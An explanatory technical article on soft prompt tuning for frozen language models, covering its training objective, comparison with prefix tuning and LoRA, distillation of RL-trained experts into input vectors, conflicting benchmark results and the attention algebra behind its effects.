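# Soft prompts: what trained input vectors can draw out of a frozen language model, and what that shows about its capabilities

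## What is a soft prompt, and how is it trained?

A soft prompt is a short sequence of vectors, rather than words, that is added to a language model's input alongside the user's text to change the output. An optimisation procedure learns the vectors from example data while the model's own weights, usually billions of them, stay fixed. Researchers introduced the technique in 2020 and 2021 to avoid the expense of retraining a model for every new task. Soft prompts can also provide evidence about a model's capabilities, because if a few vectors in the input are enough to make an unchanged model solve problems it used to fail, the model may have had the ability all along.

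### The model underneath

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. It first looks up each token's row in a large matrix and replaces the token with that row, a vector of thousands of numbers called its embedding. A stack of layers then transforms these vectors. In each layer, an operation called attention lets each position draw information from other positions (in most current models, only earlier ones), mostly from those whose contents best match what the position is computing. Networks of this design are called transformers. From the last layer's output, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. To write text, it picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the input and repeats.

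In pretraining, developers run the model over a very large body of text and adjust its weights so that the token that came next gets a higher probability. The result is a base model, and all training after that is post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers continue the same kind of training on chosen examples of questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own answers, a program or a second model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable. For mathematics, the score can be 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else.

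Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one model's next-token probabilities are from another's. It is the sum, over every token v, of q(v) times the natural logarithm of q(v)/p(v), where q(v) is the token's probability under the first model and p(v) is its probability under the second. The sum is zero when the models agree. If the first model splits its probability 90 to 10 between two tokens and the second splits it 50 to 50, the divergence is about 0.37. Many RL recipes include a KL penalty to keep the model close to its starting version, and researchers also use KL divergence to measure how closely a model with a soft prompt imitates a fine-tuned one.

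### Vectors in the place of words

Later papers mostly follow the definition in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021). If each embedding has d numbers, a text of n tokens becomes a matrix X with n rows and d columns. The soft prompt is another matrix, P, with L rows and d columns. The model takes P stacked on top of X and processes the L + n rows as it would the embeddings of an ordinary text of that length.

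Each row of P in a hard prompt, which is made of ordinary tokens, must come from the embedding table, but a soft prompt can use any point in the d-dimensional space, including points far from every word. The survey *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (2021) describes this as dropping the constraint that the vectors be embeddings of natural-language words. *Learning How to Ask* (Qin and Eisner, 2021) gives an example of how this helps. To get a date of death from a model, one might have it complete the phrase "Mary Cassatt performed until his death in". The wording suits a male singer, but Cassatt was a female painter. Training can shift the vectors for "performed" and "his" until they no longer imply an occupation or a sex, so nobody has to find English words that are vague in the right way.

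One can think of the vectors as new words. After training, *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) appends the L vectors to the embedding table as L extra rows and gives each one a new special token, so that standard serving software can run the model without modification. A query without the new tokens gets the original model's behaviour.

Soft prompts can accompany written instructions or replace them, and models differ in how well they perform without the instructions. *Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026) trained soft prompts for models that grade text. Qwen 3.5 9B did at least as well with the soft prompt alone as with both the soft prompt and a written grading rubric. Llama 3.1 8B did worse on every dimension without the rubric, and its agreement score for toxicity fell from 0.752 to 0.583.

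The sizes are small next to the models. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, put 256 vectors into the input of a 20-billion-parameter model whose embeddings have 2,880 numbers each. That makes 256 × 2,880 = 737,280 trained numbers, about one for every 27,000 frozen weights. Erkan, Boll and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-Prompt Tuning for Fair and Efficient LLM Benchmark Evaluation*, used only 10 vectors, roughly 0.0006% of the parameters of a 7-billion-parameter model. (At 4,096 numbers per vector, a common width for models of that size, the count is 40,960.)

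### The objective and a single training step

Training needs a set of pairs (x, y), each an input with a target output. The targets may be human labels, as in Lester and colleagues' experiments. They may also come from another model: Zhang and colleagues sampled answers from an expert that had been through RL, kept those that passed an automatic check, and trained the prompt on them. Their objective, with θ standing for the frozen weights, is

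`P* = arg min over P of the average, over pairs (x, y), of −(1/|y|) Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | P, x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)`

Training searches for the P under which the frozen model gives the target tokens the highest probability, each token conditional on the prompt, the question and the target tokens before it. The loss is the negative log-likelihood, so a target token with probability 0.5 contributes 0.69 and one with probability 0.9 contributes 0.11. Dividing by |y|, the number of tokens in the answer, stops long answers from dominating. Apart from that division, pretraining and SFT use the same objective, but they update every weight, while soft prompt training updates only P, one small matrix.

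Lester and Constant (2022) describe a training step in *Guiding Frozen Language Models with Learned Soft Prompts*. The procedure takes a batch of examples (32 in the original experiments), attaches the current P to each embedded input and runs the model forward. The model outputs a probability for every target token, and the loss is computed from these probabilities. Only the answer tokens count towards the loss, not the prompt or question positions.

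The backward pass then starts from the loss and moves down through the layers, computing how much a small change in each intermediate number would raise or lower the loss. The frozen weights act as fixed multipliers in this calculation. Changing one number in P changes what later positions pick up by attention in the first layer, which changes what they compute in the second, and so on up to the output probabilities. Backpropagation follows this chain in reverse and ends at the input with a matrix G of the same shape as P, which holds the slope of the loss with respect to each trained number. In full fine-tuning the optimiser would also need a slope for every weight, but here it needs only G. The simplest update replaces P with P − ηG, where η is the learning rate, and training then moves on to the next batch.

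Training length varies widely. Lester and colleagues trained for 30,000 steps, and Zhang and colleagues trained for 200 in their main experiments. In Erkan's blog post, which has the same title as the paper, training takes about 80 steps, or a minute and a half for a 7-billion-parameter model. Deleting P afterwards always restores the original model exactly.

A soft prompt can be trained without target answers. Xu, Chen and Chen (2026), in *How You Begin is How You Reason*, trained soft prompts by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The frozen model samples several answers with a prompt attached, a checker marks each right or wrong, and the update adjusts the prompt to make the better answers in the group more probable. They left out the usual KL penalty because they wanted the prompts to push the model into unfamiliar lines of reasoning.

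### What each method of adaptation may change

Soft prompts are closely related to other methods, and the names overlap confusingly in the literature. The surest way to tell the methods apart is by what each allows training to change.

*Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) also adds invented positions before the text, but trains the vectors at those positions in every layer. With a soft prompt, only the input vectors are trained, and the frozen network computes each later layer's vectors from the layer before. Prefix tuning replaces these computed vectors with trained ones, and the rest of the text attends to them. *P-Tuning v2* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2021) adapted this method to classification and labelling tasks, usually adding a new output layer with its own weights.

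Full fine-tuning can change every weight in a model. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) instead adds the product of two thin matrices to a chosen weight matrix and trains only the thin matrices. For a 2,880 by 512 matrix, a rank-5 change requires training 5 × (2,880 + 512) = 16,960 numbers instead of nearly 1.5 million. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained such an adapter on two matrices in each of 24 layers, a total of 814,080 numbers.

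| Method | What may change | Where it enters | Size in the examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard prompt | The choice of existing tokens | Input | No trained numbers |
| Soft prompt | L free vectors | Input | 40,960 to 737,280 numbers |
| Prefix tuning | Free vectors at the prefix positions | Every layer | About 0.1% of the model |
| P-tuning v2 | The same, usually with a new output layer | Every layer | 0.1% to 3% |
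| LoRA | Low-rank additions to weight matrices | Inside chosen layers | 814,080 numbers at rank 5 |
| Full fine-tuning | Every weight | Everywhere | 100% |

SFT and RL are not in the table because they are ways of producing a training signal, and either can be used with full fine-tuning, LoRA or a soft prompt.

*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares fine-tuning to reshaping a landscape, and prompting to moving the starting point of a path across it. This difference is why input-only training is useful for studying what a model's weights already hold. A network is a function from input vectors to output probabilities. LoRA and full fine-tuning replace that function with a slightly different one, and any new behaviour could come from the change. Prefix tuning leaves the weights alone, but it can place a vector in a middle layer that the layers below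 would never have produced for any input. A soft prompt changes only the input vectors, so the original function does all the computation between the input and the answer.

Training only input vectors limits what a soft prompt can do. Li and Liang rank soft prompts as more expressive than hard prompts but less expressive than trained prefixes. Any hard prompt is also a possible soft prompt, and a trained prefix can reproduce the effect of any soft prompt, but neither holds in reverse. In their test on turning tables of restaurant data into sentences, ten trained vectors at the input of GPT-2 scored 62.2 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference texts, while the full prefix scored 69.7. Liu, Ji and colleagues attribute the limitation to the small number of trainable parameters and the rather indirect influence of input embeddings on the prediction. A soft prompt's failure is therefore only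 weak evidence that the model lacks an ability, since a more expressive method might have drawn it out.

### Origins

The idea grew out of frustration with hard prompts. GPT-3 showed in 2020 that a written instruction with a few examples could get a frozen model to do a new task, but the results depended heavily on wording. *GPT Understands, Too* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) reports that when a model had to name the country where something is located, inserting the single word "In" before the blank raised accuracy from 31.4% to 51.1%. Several groups had written programs to search for better wordings, but this was difficult because a token cannot change by a small amount, so there is no gradient to follow. Soft prompts avoid this problem by using vectors, which can be adjusted in small steps along a gradient.

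In a paper submitted in November 2020, Qin and Eisner tuned fill-in-the-blank prompts for factual questions and also tried small trained adjustments at every layer. Prefix tuning and *GPT Understands, Too* appeared as manuscripts soon after. P-tuning, the method in the latter, generates prompt vectors with a small auxiliary network, on the theory that they should depend on one another. The model stayed frozen in the tests of factual knowledge, but on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, the experimenters trained the model's weights along with the prompt, so those results don't isolate the prompt's effect.

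Lester and colleagues, who developed their method at the same time as Li and Liang, trained vectors only at the input layer and found that this matched full fine-tuning once the model reached 11 billion parameters. P-tuning v2 followed in October 2021 and returned to training vectors at every layer, mainly to help smaller models.

### Starting points and learning rates

The initial values of P can strongly affect how well the trained prompt works. Lester and colleagues compared starting from random numbers between −0.5 and 0.5, the embeddings of common words, and the embeddings of the answer labels (for a yes-or-no task, the words "yes" and "no"). The labels worked best. The differences were large in small models and disappeared at 11 billion parameters. Li and Liang found that with little training data, starting from random values gave poor and erratic results, while starting from real words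 helped, even irrelevant ones like "elephant" and "divide".

Qin and Eisner, however, did nearly as well starting from random vectors as from sensible prompts, with models far smaller than 11 billion parameters. This may be partly because they drew the random vectors from a distribution fitted to the model's word embeddings, so the prompt began at the right scale and in roughly the right region.

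Many recent papers initialize the soft prompt from text. Xu and colleagues used written descriptions of different reasoning strategies. *Improving Complex Reasoning with Dynamic Prompt Corruption* (2025) used a complete worked problem from the training set for two of its three models. Starting from text is sensible engineering, but it means the prompt contains a hint about the task before training begins.

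The learning rate is the other sensitive setting. Lester and colleagues used 0.3, three hundred times the rate at which they fine-tuned the whole model, and Lester and Constant say the large value was important for good results. Zhang and colleagues started at 0.03 with one optimiser and 0.01 with another. *Dynamic Prompt Corruption* used 0.001, and P-tuning's factual tests used 0.00001. These figures are not directly comparable, since optimisers scale their steps differently and P-tuning trains its vectors through the auxiliary network. A bad choice could still ruin an experiment, because optimisers of the widely used Adam family move each number by roughly the learning rate per step, whatever the size of the slope. In 200 steps, a number can move by about 2 at a rate of 0.01 but only about 0.002 at 0.00001, which may leave the prompt practically where it began. Li and Liang found direct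 training of a prefix "very sensitive to the learning rate and initialization", so they had a large feedforward network compute the prefix from a smaller trained matrix. After training, they needed to keep only the prefix.

### Elicited or supplied

Suppose a frozen model that used to fail a test now passes it with the trained vectors P in front of the question. P may have elicited an ability, meaning that the weights already contained what the task requires and P only activated it. Or P may have supplied much or all of the ability by adding information that the weights lacked.

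The early papers on factual recall took the first view. Qin and Eisner concluded that "language models know more than we realized", and Liu, Zheng and colleagues wrote that their prompts evoke stored knowledge. The title *Your Model Already Knows* makes the same claim. This reading is natural because the pretrained weights do all the computing and P is tiny by comparison. A ten-vector prompt seems too small to contain a method for solving equations.

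But P is small only by comparison. Zhang and colleagues store their 737,280 numbers at 32 bits each, which takes 2.9 megabytes, as much as several novels in plain text. A hard prompt of 256 tokens from a vocabulary of 200,000 can hold about 560 bytes. Training surely leaves most of the soft prompt's capacity unused, so its size doesn't measure what it contains, but it has room for far more than an instruction. Lester and Constant cite as an advantage that a soft prompt can fill this room with information condensed from thousands or millions of examples, where a written prompt could usually fit fewer than 50. Zhang and colleagues write of "adding capabilities through the input", which suggests that the prompt supplies capabilities the model lacked.

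Both readings can be true of the same prompt, in proportions that depend partly on the training data and the amount of training. A prompt trained on worked solutions can absorb material from them. RL, as in Xu and colleagues' experiments, only scores answers that the frozen model itself produced, so it can't reinforce an ability that never shows up in those answers. Erkan and colleagues want to measure what a model knows without penalising it for writing "It is Berlin" where the benchmark expects a fixed answer format. They limit training to 10 vectors and 80 steps so that the prompt has room to learn the format but too little to learn the subject. They wouldn't need this limit if a soft prompt could only bring out what was already in the model.

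## How closely can a soft prompt reproduce a fine-tuned model?

On some tasks, a frozen model with a soft prompt scores within a point or two of a fine-tuned copy. On others, the soft prompt doesn't improve the model or makes it worse. The result depends on the model's size, the training examples and, to a surprising degree, settings such as the learning rate.

### Model size and the gap to full fine-tuning

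In the classic comparison, Lester and colleagues (2021) tested T5, a family of Google models in five sizes, on the eight English tasks of SuperGLUE, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. For each task and size, they trained a 100-vector prompt on the frozen model and, separately, fine-tuned every weight of another copy. They published the scores by size only as a graph, but *SPoT* (Vu, Lester and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up from the same group, gives the numbers.

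| T5 parameters | Full fine-tuning | Soft prompt | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 62.8 | 59.8 | 3.0 |
| 220 million | 73.7 | 63.1 | 10.6 |
| 770 million | 81.3 | 74.5 | 6.8 |
| 3 billion | 83.1 | 79.2 | 3.9 |
| 11 billion | 89.9 | 88.8 | 1.1 |

From 220 million parameters upwards, the gap between soft prompts and full fine-tuning shrinks with each increase in model size. The smallest model doesn't fit this pattern, but full fine-tuning doesn't achieve much there either. At 11 billion parameters, the prompt has 409,600 trained numbers, or 0.004% of the model. The remaining one-point difference in score may not mean much, since the prompts for the largest model averaged 90.5 in Lester and colleagues' own paper. A single vector was enough for strong results in that model, while most of the smaller models needed about 20.

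The smaller models fell short partly because of how their prompts were trained. The scores in the table come from 30,000 training steps. When Vu and colleagues trained for 262,144 steps instead, the 220-million-parameter model rose from 63.1 to 66.6. When they also started from a prompt already trained on a mixture of other language tasks, it reached 73.2, almost the same as full fine-tuning. Better prompts therefore existed that the original procedure had not found. The comparison with full fine-tuning is uneven, though, because the extra tasks gave the prompt more training data. A model whose weights had also been trained on those tasks beforehand scored 79.2.

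T5 was pretrained to fill gaps in text, which were shown by special markers, so the original models had never simply continued a passage. Before freezing them, Lester and colleagues trained them for another 100,000 steps on ordinary next-token prediction. Without this extra training, the mid-sized models often failed to produce any valid answer label and scored 0% on many tasks. Full fine-tuning could overcome the effects of the gap-filling pretraining, but a soft prompt mostly couldn't, except in the largest model.

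Other groups also found that the gap narrows as models grow. Liu, Ji and colleagues saw this between 2 and 10 billion parameters in a different family of models, although prompts at the input did much worse on extracting answers from passages than on simpler tasks. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, saw it in translation and summarisation with models of 1 to 16 billion parameters, but the amount of data also mattered. Soft prompts did better than LoRA with a few thousand examples and worse with more, and full fine-tuning gained the most from additional data. Lengthening the prompt from 50 vectors to as many as 600 made almost no difference.

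A soft prompt can match a fine-tuned model on the task both were trained on and still perform differently on a related one. Lester and colleagues trained a soft prompt and a fully fine-tuned model to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, and the two scored 94.8 and 94.9 respectively. They then tested both, without further training, on questions from other sources. On school textbooks, the soft prompt scored 66.8 and the fine-tuned model 54.3, but on questions about film plots the fine-tuned model was ahead by 1.2 points. The researchers suggest that freezing the weights prevents the model from memorising quirks of the training set.

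### Copying an expert trained by reinforcement learning

SuperGLUE answers are mostly a word or two long. By 2026 the more interesting question was whether a soft prompt could reproduce what reinforcement learning (RL) does to a model that writes thousands of tokens of reasoning or works through a software repository. Zhang, Yang and colleagues tested this on pairs of publicly released models, saved before and after RL. The earlier model, which stays frozen, is the student, and the later one is the teacher, or expert.

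For each pair, they trained a 256-vector prompt on the teacher's answers that passed the automatic check, and placed it at the start of the system message (the text that comes before the user's question). The training used only the text of those answers, not the teacher's weights or next-token probabilities.

To measure success, Zhang and colleagues define recovery as the share of the teacher's gain that the prompted student reproduces:

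`R = (score with prompt − student's score) / (teacher's score − student's score) × 100%`

A prompt that does nothing has a recovery of 0%, and one that brings the student level with the teacher has a recovery of 100%. One teacher, DeepSWE, is a programming agent built by RL from the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen3-32B. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that a model must fix by editing code, the student solves 24.90% without the soft prompt and 45.65% with it, while DeepSWE solves 44.05%. The prompt's gain is 20.75 points and the teacher's is 19.15, so recovery is 20.75 / 19.15, or 108%.

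The full test covered 23 settings: ten in mathematics, seven in programming and six in which the model acts as an agent over many steps. The models had 7 to 35 billion parameters and came from many developers, who had used different RL methods. Recovery was at least 90% in 22 of the 23 settings, and in 15 the prompted student matched or beat its teacher.

| Expert and task | Student | Teacher | With prompt | Recovery |
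|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B, programming | 50.17 | 52.87 | 52.55 | 88% |
| Qwen3-Swallow-8B, mathematics | 63.68 | 83.01 | 82.28 | 96% |
| Nemotron-Cascade-8B, programming | 55.73 | 69.39 | 69.56 | 101% |
| DeepSWE, software problems | 24.90 | 44.05 | 45.65 | 108% |
| SkyRL-Agent-7B, software problems | 11.40 | 12.80 | 13.60 | 157% |
| TMax-27B, command-line tasks | 43.45 | 46.07 | 48.69 | 200% |

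A soft prompt can outperform the fine-tuned model it copies, plausibly because it trains only on that model's correct answers. This filtering isn't essential, however. For GPT-OSS-Swallow, a 20-billion-parameter mathematics model, recovery was 96.1% with correct answers only and still 90.5% when nearly a third of the training answers were wrong. Recovery fell below 90% in only one setting, probably because MiMo-7B's developers hadn't released their RL questions for programming, so the prompt had to train on questions from another project.

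### How far to trust the recovery figures

The very high percentages deserve little weight. TMax-27B's 200% comes from 267 attempts, three at each of 89 tasks. The student succeeded in 116 attempts without the soft prompt and 130 with it, while the teacher succeeded in 123. SkyRL's 157% comes from a teacher that solved seven more problems than the student and a prompted student that solved eleven more. When the teacher's gain is this small, a few lucky attempts can produce a large ratio, and Zhang and colleagues say these ratios need to be read alongside the absolute scores. Every recovery above 120% in their table comes from a teacher that had gained less than 8 points.

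The result holds even without the small gains. The teacher gained at least 10 points in eight of the settings, and recovery in those ranged from 92% to 108%. The 92% is for Nemotron-Cascade-8B on software problems, and it isn't a fair comparison. The prompted student received the teacher's predictions of where each bug was, while the unprompted student and the teacher had to find the bugs themselves. Finding the bug is a large part of the work, so it's unclear how much of the improvement from 23.60% to 33.75% came from the prompt. In the other seven settings, recovery was at least 96%.

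The choice of checkpoint is a more general problem. Zhang and colleagues saved several versions of each prompt during training, tested them on the evaluation benchmarks and reported the best. Some of the apparent success therefore comes from selection, and the effect can be sizeable. In one run with GPT-OSS-Swallow, recovery peaked at 92.6% after 180 updates and fell to 85.7% by the end of training. That run used untuned settings, so the difference is probably smaller elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues call these results exploratory because of this selection.

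The table compares each prompted student with an RL expert, but not with the same student fully fine-tuned on the same verified answers. It therefore shows that a soft prompt can reproduce most of an expert's gain, but leaves open whether ordinary fine-tuning on those examples would have reproduced more.

### Prompt length, and a LoRA of the same size

Much shorter prompts also work. Zhang and colleagues trained prompts of different lengths on GPT-OSS-Swallow, where the student scored 76.7 in mathematics and the teacher 90.5. The prompts recovered 51% of that gap with 2 vectors, 74% with 8, 90% with 32, 93% with 256 and 88% with 512. The 2-vector prompt, which is 5,760 numbers in this model, raised the score by about 7 points.

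The drop at 512 vectors can't be due to a lack of capacity, because a longer prompt has more free parameters than a shorter one. Longer prompts seem to be harder to train. *One Student, Many Teachers* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much steeper drop for a small Qwen model, whose mathematics score fell from 51.0 at 400 vectors to 29.0 at 800. Each of the five points in the GPT-OSS sweep is the best checkpoint of a single run, so the order of the last three could easily change in a repeat. The steep rise from 2 to 32 vectors is much less likely to change.

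Zhang and colleagues also trained a LoRA adapter, about 10% larger than the prompt, for the same model on the same 28,946 correct answers. The adapter recovered 95.72% of the teacher's 13.7-point gain and the soft prompt 96.06%, a negligible difference of about 0.05 points. Being able to change the computation in all 24 layers gave LoRA no advantage on this task over a prompt that could change only the input. The comparison covers one model and one task, and the adapter was limited to two matrices per layer, so the tie may not hold for larger adapters or harder material.

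Benchmark scores are a coarse measure of resemblance, since two models can get the same questions right in different ways. For a finer measure on GPT-OSS-Swallow, Zhang and colleagues ran the teacher, the student and the student with the soft prompt over the same written answers to 100 mathematics questions, and compared their next-token probabilities at every position. On answers the teacher had written, the soft prompt reduced the student's average KL divergence from the teacher from 0.225 to 0.030, which closes 86.8% of the gap. Written instructions to check the work closed at most 2.1%. On answers the student had written, the soft prompt closed 86.5%, so the resemblance doesn't depend on the teacher having written the text.

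The imitation is close but not exact, and the differences per token add up over a long answer. At 0.03 per token, the total over 1,000 tokens is roughly 30, which would be more than enough for someone with access to both models' probabilities to tell which one wrote the text.

### Joining four prompts

Zhang and colleagues designed their method mainly to combine experts. Developers often train separate RL experts for separate fields and then have to merge them into one model, which usually means training or averaging the weights again whenever they add an expert. It is simpler to train one soft prompt per expert and put the prompts one after another in the input.

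The researchers tried this with four experts that another group had made from one 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, in mathematics, programming, science and following instructions. They trained each 256-vector prompt separately. Because each prompt would later come after other prompts, they put unrelated text before it in half of the training examples, so that it would learn to work with other text before it. With other settings equal, this raised the joined prompts' average from 64.5 to 66.6.

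| | Mathematics | Programming | Science | Instructions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student alone | 55.94 | 58.61 | 44.38 | 42.71 | 50.41 |
| The RL expert for each field | 81.77 | 66.92 | 50.44 | 67.33 | 66.61 |
| The prompt for each field, alone | 80.89 | 64.67 | 49.24 | 66.71 | 65.38 |
| All four prompts joined | 80.47 | 64.67 | 57.77 | 68.42 | 67.83 |
| One model retrained on all four experts | 83.28 | 66.24 | 55.21 | 66.42 | 67.79 |

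The prompts in the third row avoid the checkpoint problem because Zhang and colleagues used the final version of each, although they chose the optimiser and learning rate with the help of the instruction-following test. Recovery averages 92%, which agrees well with the larger table. It is about 97% in mathematics and in following instructions, 80% in science and 73% in programming. The shortfalls in science and programming are only 1.2 and 2.3 points, but they suggest that "at least 90%" is a little too high as a general rule when nobody selects the best checkpoint.

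As the four prompts were joined one by one, the average rose from 50.41 to 60.99 with instruction following, 61.67 with science, 63.67 with programming and 67.83 with mathematics. The final average was slightly above that of the four experts, each tested in its own field, and level with that of a model whose weights had been retrained on all four fields. Joining the prompts in reverse order gave nearly the same average, 67.72.

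The joined prompts' lead over the experts comes from science. On the other three tests, the joined prompts average 71.2 and the experts 72.0. The science expert had gained only 6 points, and the mathematics prompt seems to have helped in science more than the science prompt did. Removing the mathematics prompt lowered the science score by 6.5 points, while removing the science prompt, in the reversed order, lowered it by only 1.5. The retrained model also beat the science expert by nearly 5 points, so this kind of transfer isn't unique to soft prompts.

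The prompts also interfere with each other. Adding the programming prompt cut the instruction-following score from 66.71 to 64.58, and the score recovered only when the mathematics prompt was added. Attaching all four prompts raised the mean score on six benchmarks outside the four fields from 50.3 to 56.6, mainly through better results on tool use and harder reasoning problems, though truthfulness fell by 0.4 points. Zhang and colleagues have shown this on one model with four fields. At 256 positions each, fifty prompts would fill 12,800 positions of the input, and nobody knows whether so many would still work together.

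### Why PEFT-Bench found the opposite

Taken alone, *PEFT-Bench* (Belanec, Pecher and colleagues, 2025) suggests that soft prompts barely work. It compares seven methods that update few or no original weights, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model, on 27 datasets of language understanding, mathematics and programming. LoRA averaged 80.1, while soft prompts of 100 vectors averaged 50.0. BitFit, which trains only bias terms (constants added inside a layer), averaged 75.3 with fewer than half as many trained numbers as the soft prompt.

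Attaching a trained soft prompt even made the model worse than it was with no training. A simple average of the untouched model's published scores is about 57, higher than the average with the soft prompt. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text, the score fell from 62.2 to 23.6 with the soft prompt, while LoRA reached 94.8.

Model size can't explain the conflict, because an 8-billion-parameter model is well within the range where Zhang and colleagues succeeded, and several of their student models are about that large. A lack of expressive power is also an unlikely cause, since prefix tuning, the more expressive method, averaged only 45.9 in Belanec and colleagues' test (with 32 positions instead of 100).

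The detailed scores suggest that the training was at fault. On 11 of the 27 datasets, the model's score with the soft prompt was within two points of its score without it. On QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing, the untouched model scored 0.5, the soft prompt 0.7 and LoRA 88.2. Scores that near zero usually mean that the model hardly ever produces a valid label. Over 360,000 labelled examples should have been enough to fix that if the soft prompt was learning at all.

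Belanec and colleagues used one learning rate, 0.00005, for all seven methods. That is an ordinary value for LoRA, but Ma and colleagues trained soft prompts with the same optimiser at 0.005, a hundred times higher, and Zhang and colleagues used 0.01 in several runs. *PPT* (2021), an early study of prompt tuning with few examples, found that prompts need a much larger learning rate than full fine-tuning, and searched between 0.005 and 0.05. *Residual Prompt Tuning* (2023) reports that the best rate also varies by task in SuperGLUE, so any single rate will suit some datasets badly.

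By a rough calculation, such a prompt can change very little during training. CB, one of the smallest datasets, has 250 training examples, which gives about 560 updates under the benchmark's settings. With an optimiser of this type, those updates could change each number in the prompt by at most about 0.014, whereas 200 updates at a learning rate of 0.01 allow a change of about 2. The prompts started as 100 words drawn at random from the vocabulary, so some may have ended as little more than random words in front of the question, which would explain how training made the model worse.

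The learning rate probably explains only part of the result. QQP allows more than 800,000 updates, so even tiny steps could add up if most of them pointed in the same direction. But each update used only four examples, so the steps may have largely cancelled out. Belanec and colleagues conclude that soft prompts are harder to train and would need tuning for each dataset. Their benchmark is a fair measure of what a user gets from common default settings, but it doesn't measure well what soft prompts can do.

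The training examples also differ. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the target answers come from a fine-tuned version of the model being prompted. The two models already agree on most tokens, so the prompt only has to make a modest change. Belanec and colleagues trained on the datasets' own labels and reference solutions, which an instruction-tuned model might never have written. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, every method lowered the score. The soft prompt lowered it least, from 79.2 to 73.6, while LoRA lowered it to 69.1. Scores probably fell because the model learned to imitate solutions shorter than its own.

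Two smaller comparisons fall between the extremes. *LoRA-PAR* (2025) tests LLaMA-2-7B on the same school problems. Two passes through the data raised the model's score from 13.3% to 26.3% with a soft prompt and to 31.9% with LoRA, so the prompt achieved 70% of LoRA's gain. Ma and colleagues trained 400-vector prompts on four tasks and, unlike Zhang and colleagues, compared them with full fine-tuning on the same examples. With Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the prompts averaged 50.4 and full fine-tuning 49.2, from a start of 21.2. The prompts' lead comes entirely from a biology test with 50 questions, and full fine-tuning was ahead by about 2 points on the other three tasks. The result is still notable for a model with under 2 billion parameters, because T5's prompts had lagged well behind fine-tuning at that size.

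Phi-4-mini-instruct, the second model in Ma and colleagues' study, averaged 39.3 before training, 51.3 with soft prompts and 56.4 after full fine-tuning, so the prompts recovered 70% of the gain. Most of the shortfall was in science questions, where full fine-tuning gained 20 points and the soft prompt 8. On the same questions, the smaller Qwen model's prompt recovered 94% of the gain, so the subject alone can't explain the shortfall, even if science requires new facts that are harder to fit into a prompt than a style of reasoning. Phi-4-mini had already been instruction-tuned and the Qwen model hadn't, which may matter, but two models are too few to tell.

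## How do a few input vectors change what a frozen transformer does?

A soft prompt can influence the rest of the text only through attention. The other main part of a transformer layer, the feedforward network, transforms the vector at each position separately, so it can't carry information from the prompt to the question or the answer. In the simplest case, with one extra vector in one attention step, a little algebra gives the exact effect.

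### One extra vector in one attention step

An attention layer contains several heads that run in parallel, each with its own frozen matrices. A head turns the vector at every position into three new ones: a query, a key and a value. It then computes a score s(i,j) for each pair of positions, which is the dot product of i's query with j's key, divided by a constant. Exponentiating the scores and dividing each by their sum gives attention weights A(i,j) that add up to 1. The output at position i is the average of the values v(j), weighted by attention:

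`A(i,j) = exp(s(i,j)) / Σᵣ exp(s(i,r))`

`t(i) = Σⱼ A(i,j) v(j)`

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, worked out what happens when a single trained vector p goes in front of the text. The scores among the real tokens stay the same, because neither their vectors nor the frozen matrices have changed. The only difference is one more term, exp(s(i,p)), in the sum under the fraction. If a(i) is the attention weight that position i now gives to p, the new weights and output are

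`A_new(i,j) = (1 − a(i)) × A(i,j)`

`t_new(i) = (1 − a(i)) × t(i) + a(i) × v(p)`

Suppose a position attends to two tokens with weights of 0.75 and 0.25, from exponentiated scores of 3 and 1. Adding a prompt vector with an exponentiated score of 1 raises the sum from 4 to 5, so the prompt vector gets a weight of 0.20 and the two tokens' weights fall to 0.60 and 0.20. The ratio between the two tokens' weights is still 3 to 1, and no other prompt vector would change it.

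The output does change. If the two tokens have the values (4, 0) and (0, 4), the old output is (3, 1). With a prompt vector whose value is (0, 10), the new output is 0.8 × (3, 1) + 0.2 × (0, 10) = (2.4, 2.8). The second number is now the larger one, although the head still gives the first token three times as much attention as the second.

Full fine-tuning can change the query and key matrices, which determine the attention scores, so it could turn attention weights of 0.75 and 0.25 into 0.25 and 0.75. A prefix can't do that within the same layer. Petrov and colleagues use this limit to explain why a prefix failed to make a one-layer model that sorted numbers in ascending order sort them in descending order.

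### Many vectors, and when the formula holds

*Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2021) had already derived the same formula for any number of vectors. With L vectors, a(i) becomes the total attention weight on the prompt, and v(p) becomes the attention-weighted average of the L values. Since the weights depend on the query at position i, different positions can receive different shifts, but every shift is a mixture of the same L values. This restriction is loose for a long prompt. He, Ma and colleagues point out that it disappears within a head once L reaches the head's dimension, which is often 64 or 128.

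Trained prompts may leave much of this freedom unused. Petrov and colleagues trained a ten-vector prefix for GPT-2 to classify the emotion in a text, and measured how the last input token divided its attention among the ten vectors. In the first layer, the division hardly varied from one text to another, so every text received nearly the same shift. The division varied more in some later layers, and in the third layer the attention weights of three vectors changed widely. The researchers suspect that two goals conflict, because the same trained numbers determine both the key, which has to attract attention, and the value, which sets the direction of the shift.

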